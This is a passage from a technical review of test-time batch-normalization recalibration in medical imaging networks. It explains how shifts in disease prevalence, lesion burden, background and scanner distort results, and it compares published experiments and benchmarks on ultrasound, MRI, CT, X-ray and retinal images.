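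Suppose the training scans had a burden of 1% and the network learned to outline voxels with a raw response above 2, which is a normalized value of 1.82. Recalibration would raise the raw threshold in scans with a higher burden, so the patients with the most disease would get the least complete outlines. At a burden of 20%, the threshold would be 4.24, and the recalibrated network would find only 41% of the lesion voxels, compared with 97.7% for the source-only model. The Dice score would fall from about 95% to 58%.

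The error reverses when the training scans contain more disease than the new ones. If the training burden was 20% and the network recalibrates on a scan with no lesion, it marks 26% of the healthy voxels as lesion. Statistics from a single scan are most prone to this problem because burden can vary widely from patient to patient. A large cohort averages out these differences, but an error remains if the typical burden at the new site differs from the training burden.

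### Air, padding and field of view

Background is a third group of pixels, often the largest. The earlier cropping example compared scans without background to scans that were half black, but the problem also arises when the training scans already contain air. With the same responses as in that example, a network trained on scans that are half air learns from normalized values of 0.96 for average tissue and 1.73 for a lesion. If a new site uses a wider field of view and its scans are 70% air, the mean falls from 5 to 3 and the standard deviation from 5.2 to 4.7. Recalibration then gives average tissue a value of 1.49, about two thirds of the way from its training value to that of a lesion.

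A smaller patient in the same field of view also leaves more air around the body, and software that pads scans to a fixed size similarly adds black background. Changes in how much of the scan each organ fills can have a similar effect. For example, lung makes up a smaller share of a chest scan that extends further into the abdomen. Cropping can't make every patient's anatomy fill the scan in the same proportions.

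Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2021) observe in *CateNorm* that background pixels often dominate BN statistics in medical images. In a first test, they used the known outlines to adjust the brightness of each tissue type separately in scans from several datasets, then trained one network on all of them. Its score rose from 90.7% to 91.4%. Their full method runs the network twice. The first pass uses ordinary BN to produce a provisional outline, and the second uses that outline to choose a different scale and shift for each part of the image. Compared with ordinary BN, this raised the average Dice score from 90.8% to 91.5% on prostate MRI and from 85.0% to 85.9% on abdominal CT.

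Both networks had trained on scans from every site in the test, so these gains show that separating tissue types helps a little even at familiar sites. They don't measure how much harm background does when a network is recalibrated at an unfamiliar hospital. CateNorm also needs outlines for training, and mistakes in the provisional outline can carry over into the second pass.

### Why later layers are more exposed

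Early filters respond to edges and textures that healthy and diseased patients share, so the filters' class averages lie close together. If the averages are only half a standard deviation apart, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 5% moves the mean by 0.225 standard deviations. In the worked example, which represents a late layer, the mean moves by 1.8 standard deviations.

Training makes this gap wider in deeper layers, because the last layers have to separate the classes. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes the features at the final stage as tight clusters, one for each class, in roughly perpendicular directions from the centre. If one class dominates a batch, the batch mean lies close to that class's cluster. Subtracting the mean moves the cluster toward the centre and across its decision boundary,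 while the other clusters hardly move relative to their own boundaries. This is the many-class version of the harm to the majority class shown in the table above.

Scanner differences, by contrast, may be concentrated in the early layers. *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020) found that retraining the first layers of a segmentation network on labeled scans from a new source worked better than retraining the last. One could therefore recalibrate only the early layers, which Burns and Steinhardt found prevents much of the damage on photographs. But in Schneider and colleagues' work, corrupting photographs also changed the statistics of some late layers, so a partial recalibration may leave some of the scanner's effect in place.

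### Screening sites and referral hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) defines prevalence shift and acquisition shift (a change of scanner or protocol) as separate problems. Hospitals often have both at once, because the reason for a scan affects who is scanned and which machine is used.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports data on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labeling explains part of the difference, because the Mount Sinai labels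 also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. In the worked example, a network trained at 34.2% prevalence and recalibrated at 1.0% would flag 36% of healthy patients instead of 2.3%.

Scanner and disease prevalence can also change together within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable Konica Minolta machines and had a pneumonia rate of 41.1%, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines and had a rate of 32.8%. Computing separate statistics for each machine would therefore also separate the two patient groups and remove part of the real difference between them. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests a more extreme case, in which a ward reserved for COVID-19 patients has its own X-ray machine. Every scan from that machine would then show the same disease.

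Breast imaging is similarly divided into screening exams, for women without symptoms, and diagnostic exams, for women referred because of a finding. *Mammographic Assessment of a Geographically Defined Population at a Mastology Referral Hospital* reported 3.2 cancers per 1,000 screening exams and 61.7 per 1,000 diagnostic exams at one hospital in São Paulo. In the worked example, a network trained on the diagnostic group and recalibrated on the screening group would flag 9.5% of healthy women instead of 2.3%. The nineteenfold difference in cancer rates has a smaller effect than the difference in pneumonia rates because the shift in the mean depends on the absolute change in prevalence, which is only about six percentage points here.

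### When the effect is small

The worked examples assume that disease changes the response at every position in the image. BN in a convolutional network averages over all positions, so a small lesion changes the mean only slightly. If the lesion covers 2% of the positions and prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, the mean moves by 0.036 instead of 1.8. The mammography figure above is therefore probably too high for a small tumour. A disease that alters a whole organ, such as fatty liver, fits the worked examples better.

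However, a lesion can occupy a larger share of the positions in deeper layers. The network of Zech and colleagues reduces a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray to a 7-by-7 grid. A lesion 10 pixels wide covers 0.2% of the image but at least one of the 49 final positions, or 2%. Each final position also depends on a large part of the image, so the lesion may affect several.

A low lesion burden partly protects segmentation from this error. A tenfold rise in burden, from 0.1% to 1%, lowers a lesion voxel's normalized value only from 4.0 to 3.7. The error disappears if prevalence and burden match the training data, however rare or common the disease is.

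The examples also assume that one channel determines the result. A real network combines hundreds of channels, and later layers may dampen or amplify the error, so the percentages here illustrate the mechanism but don't predict a hospital's error rate. Experiments support the direction of the effect. For instance, *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) found that recalibration on photographs of diseased rice leaves tended to do more harm the more the class shares differed.

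If a single channel decided the prediction, the cohort version would preserve the order of the patients, so a new threshold could correct the errors, though choosing it would require labels or a good estimate of the prevalence. The per-batch version doesn't preserve the order. For example, a diseased patient with a response of 4 gets a normalized value of 0 in a batch of similar patients, while a healthy patient with a response of 1 gets 0.6 in a batch with 5% prevalence.

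## Controlled experiments that vary who is in the batch

According to the formulas, a recalibrated network's answer for one patient depends on how many other patients in the batch are ill. Researchers can test this by using the same network and images and changing only which images go into the batch. Any change in the network's answer for an image must then come from the batch.

### Fatty liver at the training hospital

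Vianna and colleagues trained a network to detect fatty liver on ultrasound. Their 7,529 training images came from a liver transplant centre and covered 142 people with the disease and 57 without it, scanned on seven devices. Fatty livers appeared in 84% of the images. Everyone had a biopsy, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the images.

In one experiment the researchers recalibrated on images from the same hospital, where there was no scanner shift to correct, and varied the share of fatty livers. Accuracy changed as follows:

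| Fatty livers in the batch | Source-only | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (as in training) | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| 100% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 67.2% |
| 0% | 51.6% | 21.9% |

Recalibration hurt performance at every mix except the training mix. The source-only figures also vary, but only because the network recognizes fatty livers better than healthy ones.

In the two one-class batches, the source-only network classified 48% of the healthy livers and 92% of the fatty ones as fatty. After recalibration, it classified 78% of the livers in the healthy batch and 84% of those in the fatty batch as fatty. It had lost most of its ability to tell the groups apart, and in both batches the share it classified as fatty was roughly the prevalence in its training data. The one-channel example from the theory behaves the same way. Trained at 84% prevalence, it would flag 78% of patients in either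 batch, although the close match is partly luck because the example's numbers were invented.

### A new site with a new machine

The main experiment used 550 images of 55 patients from another institution. That site had a single ultrasound machine, of a kind not in the training data, and all its patients had obesity, which affects how ultrasound travels through the body. Fatty livers appeared in 69% of the images. Vianna and colleagues computed the target statistics from the whole target set at once. They repeated the test with four levels of added speckle noise, the grainy pattern typical of ultrasound.

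| Fatty livers in the batch | Source-only | Recalibrated | Source-only, strongest noise | Recalibrated, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (original) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 72.2% | 48.0% | 59.9% |
| 0% | 34.6% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| 100% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

At the new site, recalibration with the original mix gained 5.6 points (standard deviation 4.2), even though the share of fatty livers was 15 points lower than in training. With an equal mix it gained 6.4 points, whereas recalibration with the same mix at the training hospital lost 4.7. The benefit of correcting the new site's images apparently outweighed the harm from the change in mix.

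The recalibrated model again did badly on one-class batches. If each liver's result didn't depend on the rest of the batch, accuracy at an equal mix would be the average of the healthy-only and fatty-only figures. This holds for the source-only model, where both are about 66%. The recalibrated model averaged 48% on the one-class batches but reached 72% at an equal mix, so it recognized the same kinds of liver much better when the batch contained both.

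Recalibration removed most of the effect of the noise. Across all noise levels, the recalibrated network correctly classified between 23% and 27% of healthy livers in healthy-only batches and between 72% and 74% of fatty livers in fatty-only batches. The source-only model deteriorated, so recalibration appears to gain 9.9 points on healthy livers under the strongest noise. But the recalibrated network classified about three quarters of these healthy livers as fatty. A hospital that looked only at the gain over the source-only model would miss these errors.

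### What a constructed mix leaves out

Because these experiments select from a fixed set of images, they can show that the mix causes the harm. They are weaker evidence of how much harm would occur in a real clinic. Removing images changes how common a disease is but not how severe it is. A screening clinic may see milder fatty livers than a transplant centre, and milder cases would shift the statistics less but also be harder to recognize.

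Few hospitals would collect a large cohort in which no patient, or every patient, has the disease, so the one-class batches are best read as limiting cases. The share of fatty livers at a general clinic would probably fall between 0% and 50%, and Vianna and colleagues tested no share between those two at either hospital. The new site's data also include only about 170 images of healthy livers, or about 17 patients if each contributed the average of ten images. A different 17 patients could give a noticeably different result.

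The study reports accuracy only at a fixed threshold, so it also leaves open how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

### The same test on photographs

Photographs allow finer control over the mix of classes in each batch. Vianna and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, and recalibrated it on batches of 500 images drawn from one, three, five or all ten classes.

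| Classes in the batch | Source-only, clean images | Change after recalibration | Source-only, strongest corruption | Change after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.5% | −1.6 | 53.1% | +25.2 |
| 5 | 94.9% | −15.2 | 56.5% | +9.0 |
| 3 | 95.2% | −32.4 | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| 1 | 95.0% | −75.1 | 59.2% | −42.2 |

When each batch held clean CIFAR-10 images from only one class, which needed no correction, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 19.9%. The same test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 0.8%. In both tests and in the liver experiments, accuracy on a one-class batch fell to near that class's share of the training images: 84% for fatty livers, 16% for healthy ones, 10% for a CIFAR-10 class and 0.1% for an ImageNet class.

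The table also shows how much the images must shift before recalibration helps. With all ten classes, recalibration helped at even the lightest of the five corruption levels. With five classes, it did as well as no recalibration only at the fourth level, and with three it never did. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) likewise found that the damage grows with the change in class shares and with the distance between the classes' average features.

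Vianna and colleagues computed the statistics from a batch of one class and then tested the network on all ten classes. The class used for the statistics lost the most accuracy, while the others lost less or improved slightly. A small example shows why. Suppose a late layer has two channels, and the network chooses class A if the first channel has the higher normalized value and class B if the second does. Images of A give raw responses of (4, 0) and images of B give (0, 4). With balanced training data, the stored means are (2, 2). Subtracting them turns A into (2, −2) and B into (−2, 2), so the network classifies both correctly.

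If the site recalibrates on A alone, the means become (4, 0). A then becomes (0, 0), a tie, so small variations determine the answer. B becomes (−4, 4), which is further inside its own region than before.

### Recalibrating only some of the channels

The remedy that Vianna and colleagues propose is channel-selective recalibration, which uses target statistics only in channels that respond little to class. Before release, the developer runs labeled training images through the network one class at a time and records each channel's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for class $k$. The channel's sensitivity score is

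$$S=\sum_k p_k\left[(\mu_s-\mu_k)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_k)^2\right]$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the stored values and $p_k$ is the expected share of class $k$ at the new site. A high score means that the channel's statistics change a lot when one class dominates.

At the new site, the software first treats all classes as equally common. In each BN layer, it keeps the stored statistics for the highest-scoring channels and uses target statistics for the rest. The proportion of channels that keep their stored statistics rises steadily from none in the first layer to all in the last. The network then makes provisional predictions, which the software counts to get new values of $p_k$. It then selects the channels again and runs the network a second time.

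The depth rule comes from an experiment in which the researchers recalibrated CIFAR-10 networks only up to a chosen layer. On clean images with unbalanced classes, accuracy fell slowly as they recalibrated more layers, then faster as they reached the last layers. In an earlier test by Burns and Steinhardt, accuracy on corrupted photographs of a single class fell below 50% when they recalibrated all 37 BN layers but stayed high when they left the last 16 unchanged.

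Most of the new method's benefit also comes from its depth rule. On clean one-class batches, where ordinary recalibration lost 75.1 points, applying the depth rule to randomly chosen channels reduced the loss to 21.9. Choosing channels by score reduced it to 14.1, and rescoring with the predicted labels reduced it to 8.0. With the true class shares, the loss was only slightly lower, at 7.8. The selective method gives up little of the gain from recalibration when this protection isn't needed. With all ten classes and the strongest corruption, it gained 23.1 points, compared with 25.2 for ordinary recalibration.

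The liver results are less even. Without added noise, accuracy changed as follows:

| Fatty livers in the batch | Source-only | Ordinary recalibration | Channel-selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (original) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| 0% | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| 100% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

The selective method nearly doubled accuracy on healthy livers but scored 21.4 points below the source-only model on fatty ones. With the lightest noise, it scored 25.0 points below that model on fatty livers and 2.2 points below it at the original mix. Part of the source-only model's 96.6% comes from a bias toward calling livers fatty, which it did for 65% of healthy ones. Channel selection reduces that bias, which helps healthy people but loses some correct diagnoses. Without noise, ordinary recalibration was the better choice at the new site's actual mix.

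Vianna and colleagues also ranked six methods across all the mixes and noise levels. On ultrasound, the selective method had a median rank of 1.5, compared with 3.5 for ordinary recalibration and 5.0 for the source-only model. On CIFAR-10, the source-only model came second with a median rank of 2.0, and ordinary recalibration had 4.5. These rankings weight a healthy-only batch the same as the original mix, so they favour methods that avoid severe failures over methods that do best in ordinary conditions.

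### Adjusting the classifier

Earlier methods handled changes in class proportions at the end of the network. *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 630 cases from one centre to grade liver scarring on CT in five stages. It was tested on 99 cases from centre A and 50 from centre B, where the mix of stages was different. The network had five classifiers that shared most of their layers, and each learned as though a different stage were twice as common as the others. At a new centre, the software made two altered versions of each scan, for example by rotating it or adding noise. It then adjusted the weight of each classifier to make the predictions for the two versions agree.

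Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 61.0% at centre A and from 40.7% to 50.7% at centre B, where ten points correspond to five patients. In a second task, grading COVID-19 severity on chest CT, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.2%. Tent gained at most 2.0 points on any of the three test sets.

Ma and colleagues attribute the network's poor results at the new centres to the change in case mix. As they resampled the training cases to match centre A's mix more closely, performance there improved. However, the centres' scanners may also have differed, and the experiment doesn't rule out that this contributed to the poor results. Ma and colleagues' method needs scans that reflect the new centre's patients, whereas recalibration works best on scans from patients who resemble those in the training data.

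In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) show why adjusting the classifier may not be enough. They trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, then tested it on corrupted images in batches of 64. When the class proportions in testing were similar to those in training, recomputing the statistics raised accuracy from 56.8% to 78.6%. When all classes were equally common in testing, the gain shrank to 8.5 percentage points. When the order was reversed, so that the rarest training classes became the most common in testing, recomputing lowered accuracy from 33.9% to 25.2%.

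Their adapter is a small extra network that uses the estimated class shares to adjust the final features and the classifier. Adding it to Tent raised accuracy on the reversed mix from 20.3% to 30.3%, still below the source-only model. With *NOTE*'s normalization layer, which is designed for unbalanced batches, the adapter reached 71.6%. Park and colleagues conclude that the bias in the batch statistics needs its own correction.

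Tent inherits this bias because it also recomputes the statistics. In the ultrasound test without noise, its performance fell exactly as much as that of ordinary recalibration on healthy-only and fatty-only batches. Its second step, entropy minimization, can do further damage even when the batch is balanced. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) isolated that step in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* by using networks without BN. They trained a network on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to another, where half the images showed tumour. The network predicted tumour in 15% of images before adaptation and in none afterwards. At a third hospital, adaptation raised the share of tumour predictions from 37% to 48%, close to the true share. The outcome seems to depend on how unbalanced the predictions are before adaptation.

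### Class-balanced statistics for blood cells

An uneven mix of cell types is normal in blood tests, since neutrophils usually outnumber the other white blood cells. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 15 pretrained networks, using cell images from one source. They tested the classifiers on three other datasets, with six mixes of cell types per dataset. They recomputed the mean and standard deviation of each network's final features instead of recalibrating BN layers. Differences between classes should matter most in those final features.

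They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cells and false detections and counts every cell type equally. Recomputing the statistics helped when the mix of cell types was balanced or mildly uneven. It lowered the score by 0.07 on a mix that imitated a clinical blood count and by 0.08 on one with a larger share of neutrophils. These drops are more worrying for practice than the one-class results, because laboratories see such mixes every day.

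Sharma and Tapadiva then computed the statistics in a different way. The classifier first assigns each cell to one of $K$ types, and the software averages the features within each type to get $\mu_k$. It then gives every type equal weight:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k$$

If the assignments are right, this mean doesn't depend on how common each type is. The standard deviation uses only the variation within types, which leaves out the part of the variance that depends on prevalence. The average score over the 15 networks rose in all 18 combinations of dataset and mix, by 0.059 on average. Scores for individual networks still fell in 29 of 270 cases, compared with 96 of 270 for the ordinary method.

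The gain was 61% of what the true labels would have given, because wrong assignments distort the averages. The method also leaves out any type that the classifier doesn't find. If a batch contains only one type, its features are still centred on that type's mean, so the correction wouldn't protect a healthy-only batch.

### Batch size

Small batches have noisier statistics and are also more likely to have an unusual mix. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, studied a network that had to identify, from microscope images of cells, which of 1,108 genetic changes researchers had made. Each laboratory run contained the changes in equal proportions, and recalibration raised accuracy from 70.3% to 86.0%. When they varied the batch size, accuracy was higher and steadier with larger batches, but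 with 8 images it fell severely and varied widely between repeated trials. They attribute this to noisy statistics, but a batch of 8 can contain at most 8 of the 1,108 changes, so the mix may explain part of the loss.

For the class-balanced method, Sharma and Tapadiva still found an average gain with batches of 16 cells. They recommend batches of more than 32, however, because small batches with an uneven mix gave erratic results. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a stream of photographs that mixed 15 kinds of corruption. Accuracy generally rose as they increased the batch from 32 to 1,024 images, but it stayed below the average from adapting to each corruption separately with batches of 64.

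A site can have the same disease prevalence as the training data and still produce unbalanced batches. If a share $\pi$ of its patients have the disease, the share in a batch of $n$ independent patients has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/n}$. At a prevalence of 50%, the standard deviation is 18 percentage points with 8 patients and 4 with 128.

Having several images per patient makes the problem worse. At the ultrasound site, which averaged ten images per patient, 30 consecutive images would cover about three patients. If 69% of patients have fatty livers, all three will have the disease in about a third of such batches. Recalibrating on fatty-only batches lowered performance by 24 points. Vianna and colleagues avoided this by using the whole target set as one batch, so a clinic that recalibrates on a few patients at a time may not get their gain of 5.6 points.

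## Cross-hospital tests: segmenting single images and slices

The smallest batch a clinic could recalibrate on is a single image. For a classifier, a single image is a one-class batch, the kind that hurt performance most in the fatty-liver experiments. This is less of a problem for segmentation, because the network labels every pixel and one image usually contains both the structure of interest and its surroundings. But the image's statistics still reflect one patient's anatomy as well as the scanner.

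### Twenty-four transfers between sites

Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024) tested this on three tasks in *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*. The networks outlined the grey matter of the spinal cord on MRI slices from four sites, the lungs on chest X-rays from three collections, and the blood vessels in retinal photographs from three collections. The researchers trained a separate network on each site's images and tested it on every other site with the same task, which gave 24 source-target pairs. They gave each network one test image at a time and reset it to its original state after each image.

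Averaged over the ten training sites, replacing the stored statistics with those of the test image raised the Dice score from 64.0% to 68.8%. Dice rose in 16 of the 24 pairs and fell in eight. Most of the gain came from the chest X-rays, where the average rose from 82.9% to 93.0%, and the retinal photographs, where it rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. The spinal cord average hardly changed, from 57.8% to 58.1%, because large gains and losses cancelled out.

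Results also varied with the training site. The average score of networks trained at spinal site 4 fell from 75.3% to 63.2% because of a drop from 86.0% to 44.8% at site 1. Their scores rose slightly at the other two sites. The average for networks trained on the JSRT chest collection rose from 77.5% to 89.8% because of a gain from 62.8% to 88.9% on one of the other chest collections. They lost 1.4 points on the other.

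On the images from spinal site 1, the effect of recalibration varied widely between networks. The network from site 2 lost 2.8 points, the one from site 3 gained 1.9 and the one from site 4 lost 41.2. Noise in the single-image statistics can't fully explain these differences, since all three networks received the same images. In the opposite direction, the site 1 network gained 9.8 points at site 4, although the difference between the two sites' scanners is the same both ways. A hospital therefore can't assume that recalibration will help one model because it helped another on the same scans.

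Anatomy may explain why the chest X-rays did so well. The lungs fill a large and fairly constant part of every chest X-ray, so one image resembles the whole collection. Grey matter is a small structure, and its share of the picture changes more from slice to slice. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the network began to mark tissue outside the grey matter once the statistics came mostly from the test image. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) also found that relying on the test image's statistics made segmentation worse, and attributed this to one image being too small a sample of the new site.

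### Blending and averaging

Dong and colleagues also mixed the stored statistics with those of the test image in different proportions. The last column gives the pair with the largest loss.

| Share of stored statistics | Spinal cord | Chest | Retina | Spinal site 4 to site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (source-only) | 57.8% | 82.9% | 53.3% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 61.3% | 90.4% | 56.5% | 84.8% |
| 60% | 63.0% | 92.9% | 58.1% | 82.6% |
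| 40% | 63.5% | 93.7% | 59.0% | 77.4% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| 0% (full recalibration) | 58.1% | 93.0% | 58.9% | 44.8% |

Giving the test image a weight of only 20% raised the average over the training sites to 68.6%, almost as much as full recalibration, and lowered the score in the worst pair by only 1.2 points. Giving the stored statistics a weight of 40% produced the highest average, 71.2%, which fits the earlier analysis of sampling error.

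No single blend of stored and recomputed statistics was best everywhere. Networks trained at spinal site 2 scored highest, at 72.9%, using only stored statistics, while those trained on the retinal collection CHASE scored highest, at 57.5%, using only recomputed ones. A hospital without labels can't tell which blend would work best for its own model.

InTEnt, the method Dong and colleagues propose, avoids having to choose one blend. It runs the image through the network six times, once with each blend in the table, and averages the six predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones, as measured by entropy. Its average Dice score was 71.7%, compared with 71.4% for an unweighted average of the six, so most of the benefit comes from averaging rather than from the weights. In the worst pair InTEnt scored 83.3%, so it also avoided nearly all of that loss.

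Training on the single image added almost nothing. Tent averaged 68.7%, compared with 68.8% for the new statistics alone.

### Discs, vessels and polyps

A fixed blend of stored and test-image statistics also helped to segment the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, the hollow at its centre. In *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network at each of five centres and tested it on retinal photographs from the other four. For each test image, they gave the stored statistics a weight of 80% and the image's own statistics 20%. Average Dice rose from 65.9% to 69.1%, and all five networks improved, by 0.9 to 10.0 points.

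Their full method also learns small adjustments to the brightness and colour patterns of each image. It reached 72.4%, so the blend alone accounted for about half of the gain. An earlier method of this type, from *Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023), scored 69.6% in the same test without its memory of previous images, barely more than the blend.

A weakness of the 80% figure is that Li and colleagues chose it using labeled images from the same disc and cup task. The best blends for retinal vessels in the table above kept only 20% to 40% of the stored statistics.

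The same study also tested polyp outlining on images from four centres, and these results separate the effect of new statistics from the effect of further training. A method called DUA, which moves a running average of the statistics toward the new images and trains nothing, raised average Dice from 75.8% to 77.1%. Tent, which also trains the network to be more confident, did worse than the source-only model, with scores for the four training centres that average 71.9%. The paper prints a lower average for Tent, but that figure doesn't match its own columns. Li and colleagues explain that polyps are hard to see, so a network on unfamiliar images tends to confidently outline almost nothing, and raising its confidence makes the error worse.

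Segmenting thin blood vessels carries a similar risk, since a network can become more confident by erasing a faint branch as well as by completing it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures*, but Tent still did well in many of their tests. It raised the score of a network trained on DRIVE, a collection of colour photographs, from 51.3% to 71.0% on a second collection and from 37.1% to 71.6% on a third. SAR, a variant of Tent with a different training signal, scored 71.0% and 71.4%. Since both methods recompute the statistics, the new statistics probably produced most of the improvement.

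The results were less consistent when the target images came from OCT angiography, which maps blood flow instead of taking a photograph. The DRIVE network gained 16.8 points on one such collection and 4.3 on another, but lost 5.6 on a third. One of two networks trained on angiography images also fell on the third collection, from 56.5% to 53.8%.

### Opposite results on the same heart scanners

Two recent studies tested plain recalibration on M&Ms, a public collection of cardiac MRI. Both trained a network on Siemens scans and tested it on slices from Philips, GE and Canon scanners. Recalibration lowered average Dice from 76.8% to 67.4% in *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (Huang, 2026), but raised it from 69.7% to 74.6% in *A3-TTA* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

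| Scanner | Huang, source-only | Huang, recalibrated | Wu, source-only | Wu, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 79.1% | 67.6% | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| GE | 75.1% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 73.0% |
| Canon | 72.7% | 66.8% | 72.6% | 74.4% |

Some difference in how the two studies ran recalibration seems more likely to explain their different results than the strength of their baselines. Huang's source-only model was stronger on Philips and GE scans, which left less to correct. But on Canon scans the two baselines were almost equal, and recalibration still lowered one by 5.9 points and raised the other by 1.8.

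Huang's paper offers little help in finding that difference. Huang calls it a research draft and says its records lack the number of patients, the training schedule, random seeds, the settings of the adaptation methods and any measure of uncertainty. One configuration scores 77.9% in the main comparison and 78.2% in a later one. Tent scored 74.1%, 6.6 points above plain recalibration, whereas the gap was 0.8 points on the heart in the study by Wu and colleagues. The draft is therefore a warning that recalibration can fail badly on these scanners, but weak evidence of how often it will. Wu and colleagues' result deserves more weight, because they describe the setup and ran all methods on the same network in batches of ten slices.

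Huang's best result came from averaging the predictions for 28 resized and flipped copies of each slice, without changing the network or its statistics. This raised Dice by about one point, to 77.9%, and improved the score on all three vendors' scans. A site could try this before it changes any statistics, though it requires running the network 28 times per slice.

An unchanged average score can also hide cases that adaptation made worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, tested EATA, a relative of Tent that skips unreliable images, on 230 cardiac cases from Philips scanners, resetting the network after each case. The source-only model was already strong, with an average Dice score of 84.9%. EATA didn't change the average, but 58.7% of cases got worse. EATA uses entropy-based training, so the study didn't test recalibration alone.

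### Better overlap, worse boundaries

Wu and colleagues ran the same methods on prostate MRI. They trained on 60 cases from two sites and tested on 37 cases from three others, again slice by slice. Besides Dice, they measured the average distance between the predicted and true boundaries, where lower is better.

| Test site | Dice, source-only | Dice, recalibrated | Distance, source-only | Distance, recalibrated |
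|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 83.0% | 82.6% | 2.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| E | 37.3% | 58.4% | 15.3 mm | 17.9 mm |
| F | 72.3% | 76.9% | 5.1 mm | 8.0 mm |

Recalibration raised average Dice from 63.4% to 72.2%, mostly because of site E, but moved the predicted boundaries further from the true ones at all three sites. False patches far from the prostate could produce this pattern, because a small patch barely reduces overlap but adds a large distance error. On the Canon heart scans, the boundaries also got slightly worse while Dice improved. The higher Dice score could be misleading for uses such as radiotherapy planning, where the position of the boundary matters.

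Tent did better than recalibration on the prostate, with an average Dice score of 76.5% and a distance of 4.6 mm. Its extra training improved the outlines there but made them much worse on polyps.

More elaborate methods didn't reliably beat plain recalibration. The method Wu and colleagues propose, also called A3-TTA, had the highest average Dice on both organs. It retrains the network, using the new images the network handles best as a guide. But two other methods scored below recalibration on both organs. The image-adjusting method of Chen and colleagues scored 73.2% on the heart and 66.1% on the prostate, and GraTa scored 71.7% and 66.6%. GraTa, introduced in *Gradient Alignment Improves Test-Time Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), trains on each image with two label-free signals and takes larger steps when they agree.

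InTEnt also helped little in this comparison, raising Dice by only 0.7 points on the heart and 1.3 on the prostate, although it had beaten full recalibration in its developers' own tests. Averaging over blends appears to be a cautious choice that gives up much of the gain where full recalibration works well.

### A benchmark with seven image types

The widest comparison is MedSeg-TTA, which Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*. It covers 20 methods and seven types of image, with one pair of datasets for each type. Plain recalibration isn't among the 20, so Tent is the nearest substitute. The polyp and prostate results show that Tent can do much worse or much better than plain recalibration, so its scores are only a rough guide to how recalibration would perform.

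The table compares Tent with no adaptation. The first column gives the network's score on held-out images from its own training data, which indicates how much accuracy it lost at the new site. Boundary error is the distance that 95% of boundary points stay within.

| Task | Dice at home | Dice, no adaptation | Dice, Tent | Boundary error, no adaptation | Boundary error, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
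| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 72.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 62.8 | 51.8 |
| Liver, CT | 89.5% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 13.9 | 23.1 |
| Enhancing brain tumour, MRI | 63.2% | 52.3% | 61.5% | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Brain tumour core, MRI | 63.8% | 51.1% | 60.1% | 37.0 | 5.8 |
| Whole brain tumour, MRI | 84.8% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| Skin lesions, dermoscopy | 92.8% | 85.3% | 85.6% | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| Disc and cup, retinal photographs | 95.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 13.3 | 7.2 |
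| Lungs, chest X-ray | 95.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Colorectal glands, tissue slides | 83.6% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 33.7 | 36.5 |

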